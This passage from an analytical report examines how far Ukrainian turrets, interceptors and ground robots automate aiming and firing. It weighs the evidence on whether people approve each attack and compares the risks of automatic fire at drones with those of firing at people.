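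2. **Classification.** Software compares the object with examples from its training and labels it, usually with a confidence score. "Drone" is a much easier label than "Russian drone", because both armies fly similar models.
3. **Target lock.** The software finds the same object in each new frame and keeps the gun pointed towards it.
4. **Aim correction.** The gun has to point to where the target will be when the bullet arrives. If a target crosses at speed *v* and the bullet takes time *t*, the gun must lead it by *vt*. A Shahed at 180 km/h moves 50 metres a second. A bullet averaging 800 metres a second takes 0.63 seconds to travel 500 m, so the gun has to aim about 31 m ahead. It must also aim about 2 m high, because gravity pulls the bullet down by ½*gt*².
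5. **Firing.** A person presses a button, or the software sends the command itself.

Software helps most in the fourth stage, because a human gunner can hardly judge a point 31 metres ahead of the target in empty sky. The fifth stage needs almost no computing. A turret that waits for a button press and one that fires by itself could have identical cameras, motors and programs apart from one setting, so footage of a drone being shot down can't show which kind of turret was used.

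### Where a person acts

| System | Targets | What the software does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Droid TW 12.7 | people, vehicles | helps find targets and aim | decides and fires, by the unit's account |
| Turret announced in May 2026 | drones | detects, tracks, predicts the flight path | confirms with one button |
| Sky Sentinel | drones, other aerial targets | detects, tracks, calculates, fires | sets it up and connects radar data |
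| Predator on a TerMIT robot | drones | finds and shoots down drones | unclear |
| 3rd Army Corps robot, June 2026 | aerial targets | tracks and engages | unclear |

The one-button turret is the clearest case of automated aiming. The K-2 Brigade used it first, and more than ten units now have it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. It protects soldiers from fibre-optic drones, which jamming can't stop. An operator approves each engagement, so the turret is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definitions, although Army Technology calls it one and sees the start of such weapons' deployment "at scale".

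An FPV drone at 100 km/h covers 300 m in 11 seconds, and the turret needs some of that time to detect it and aim. The operator may have a few seconds left to check and approve the software's choice, which is enough to spot an obvious mistake but probably not to tell whose drone it is.

The Sky Sentinel turret is more automated. Kyiv Post quotes its developers as saying that a crew only has to place it and feed it radar data, after which it detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously". In *Sky Sentinel*, a US Army paper, Serowik (2026) also describes the turret as engaging targets autonomously and recommends that the army adopt similar systems. Serowik puts the cost at $150,000 per turret and lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses.

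Such tests have official backing. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Forms Test Unit for Robotic Air Defense Systems* reports that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said a pilot unit was testing in combat conditions modules that can detect and destroy aerial targets without human input. None of this shows how often a turret has fired without a person's approval.

The evidence for mobile turrets is weaker. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced that the Predator turret on a TerMIT robot finds and shoots down drones independently (UNN's *Ukraine created a robot with an AI-turret that shoots down Russian drones*). He may have meant that the turret needs no human approval to fire, or only that nobody has to aim it.

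It is also unclear who fires the weapon on the 3rd Army Corps' air-defence robot. The Milwaukee Independent reported that the corps unveiled an AI-enabled system in June 2026 "capable of autonomously tracking and engaging aerial targets". The report does not identify the maker or weapon or include test results, and no known public statement from the corps or a manufacturer explains who fires.

The claim is plausible, since Sky Sentinel's developers had already advertised the same ability on a fixed mount. But Army Technology used similar language for a turret that fires only after someone presses a button. Until the corps or the maker explains how the system fires, the report is evidence that the corps showed off an automated system, but poor evidence that a ground robot has fired in combat without a person's approval.

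### Why aiming may advance before driving

Vitaliy Goncharuk, the former AI committee chairman, said in the Milwaukee Independent that AI in ground robots and sea drones is "certainly important for targeting". Software is likely to become good at aiming before it becomes good at driving, for several reasons.

A turret has the narrow task of finding a small moving object, usually against the sky, and solving a well-understood geometry problem. If it misses, it can often fire again. A robot driving to a trench has to deal with mud, wire and craters, and one mistake can end the trip.

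Training examples are also easier to collect for aiming than for driving. The makers of the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor drone, trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). Each new interception adds a video of much the same event, whereas a video of one muddy track is less useful for learning to drive on the next.

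A robot moving at walking pace can stop and wait for its operator, but an incoming drone leaves only seconds to react. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands robots in the 59th Brigade's Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, wants "an anti-FPV solution which is moving and has autonomy" (Rozouvan, 2026, in *DDAC 2026*).

Automating the last stretch of a drone's flight to its target can also bring quick gains. The Decoder, summarising the CSIS report on Ukrainian autonomy, gives hit rates of 10–20% for ordinary FPV drones and 70–80% for those with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a unit would need an average of five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. A person can still choose the target with either type.

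However, hardly anyone objects to letting software drive. The Lava and Achilles units could let it drive their supply robots as soon as it worked well enough, but software that can aim at a soldier may be ready long before anyone allows it to fire. Aiming will probably advance faster than driving, while permission to fire at people could come much later than either.

### Aerial targets and people

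Shooting down the wrong drone usually destroys only a drone, but shooting the wrong person may kill a civilian, a friendly soldier or someone trying to surrender, like the two Russians with the cardboard sign. International law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, so a robot that recognized Russian uniforms perfectly could still shoot someone who isn't a lawful target.

The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska made a similar argument in comments to Washington Technology. Ukrainian forces are fighting in areas where children and elderly people still live, whereas the sky just above the front contains few civilians. She called letting ground robots decide to kill in those areas "a very dangerous development".

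Militaries already act on this difference. Since about 1980, US warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. An incoming missile or drone leaves little time for a person to approve the shot, and a gun that defends a small area has fewer chances to hit the wrong target.

But some aerial targets carry people. Kyiv Post reports that Sky Sentinel can engage targets flying at up to 800 km/h, which includes helicopters and many crewed aircraft. If its software mistook a friendly helicopter for a drone, the usual reason for letting it fire on its own would no longer apply. Bullets that miss could also hit people on the ground. The case for automatic fire at drones therefore depends on accurate classification and on where the turret stands.

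### Ukraine's rules and public positions

Ukraine doesn't appear to have published a rule requiring a person to approve every attack, on land or at sea. Its position has to be inferred from what officials and soldiers say and from how the ministry describes its weapons. CSIS found that even the larger plan, to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems, was "not yet formalized into a written strategy".

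Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids attacks on civilians and on people who are surrendering and requires states to review new weapons. The protocol limits what a robot may lawfully attack, but it does not require a person to fire the weapon.

A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that "everything that happens in war must be controlled and coordinated by a soldier". This is consistent with the NC-13 deputy commander's statement to Jacoby that only a man pulls the trigger, but it is a looser standard. A soldier who switches on a turret and watches it could be said to control and coordinate it, even if the software fires each burst.

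In practice, Ukraine seems to apply different standards to attacks on people and attacks on drones. In every documented attack on people with enough detail to tell, an operator made the decision. Some systems that target drones also require an operator's confirmation, while others reportedly don't. The P1-SUN Long can detect a target 800 m away by itself, but it locks on and attacks only after an operator confirms. Fedorov said in June 2026 that another new interceptor system automates 95% of the process (Nasha Niva, 2026). The remaining 5% might be a similar confirmation.

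If Sky Sentinel works as advertised, it conflicts with the strictest reading of the official statements and with The Decoder's summary of CSIS, which says that humans still make all attack decisions. There is no confirmed case of a Ukrainian ground robot or sea drone attacking people without human approval. The OECD's entry on the crossroads robot is almost certainly not such a case, although it looks like one. The SBU's claims about target recognition at sea leave open whether a human decides to fire.

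The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because a unit that broke the norm would have little reason to announce it. "Happy", the 22-year-old who commanded a robot platoon at Lyptsi, worried about combining AI with drones. He said that sooner or later somebody would get something badly wrong, in an interview with the newsletter The Counteroffensive that the Kyiv Independent republished.

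### How few attacks ground robots make

In February 2026 a Ukrainian military representative told Rozouvan that aerial drones carry out more than 70% of successful assault missions against Russian forces and that ground robots account for "a very small portion" of lethal attacks. Yabchanka called the share of one-way robots "an insignificant fraction". Both men were at a defence conference where Yabchanka was asking for better robots, so they had little reason to play down the existing ones.

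Some units have tried armed robots and gone back to using robots mainly for supply. Pavel Shurmei of the Kastuś Kalinoŭski Regiment, a Belarusian volunteer unit, told the Milwaukee Independent that his soldiers had experimented with machine-gun robots but now use robots mainly for logistics. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War pointed out that someone has to reload an armed robot by hand and infantry must still occupy the ground. The Reuters reporters who visited NC-13 reported that robots can't clear a trench or building the way an infantry team can.

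The best counterexample is NC-13, whose deputy commander told Reuters that it runs operations virtually every day, but it is a specialised company in one of Ukraine's strongest corps. Even the corps' figures for Vivaldi mostly concern support. According to 24 Канал, NC-13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that robots took over most of the logistics and up to 90% of the evacuations and replaced about 6,000 infantrymen, but he gave no figure for attacks.

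Supporters argue that the small share reflects inexperience. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told the Milwaukee Independent that combat robots are uncommon because the military is still working out how to use them in large numbers. She estimated that replacing most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year, three to four times Zelenskyy's target for 2026. Khartiia's spokesman attributed the recent progress to training and tactics, and said that "nothing fundamentally new has appeared".

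The attack near Lyman, in which Russian drones defeated 28 robots at once, suggests that numbers alone won't be enough, though Axe argues that Ukraine is building so many robots that the next 28 might get through. Better protection from FPV drones may help them more than better aim, which is why Yabchanka's first request was for a robot that shoots down drones.
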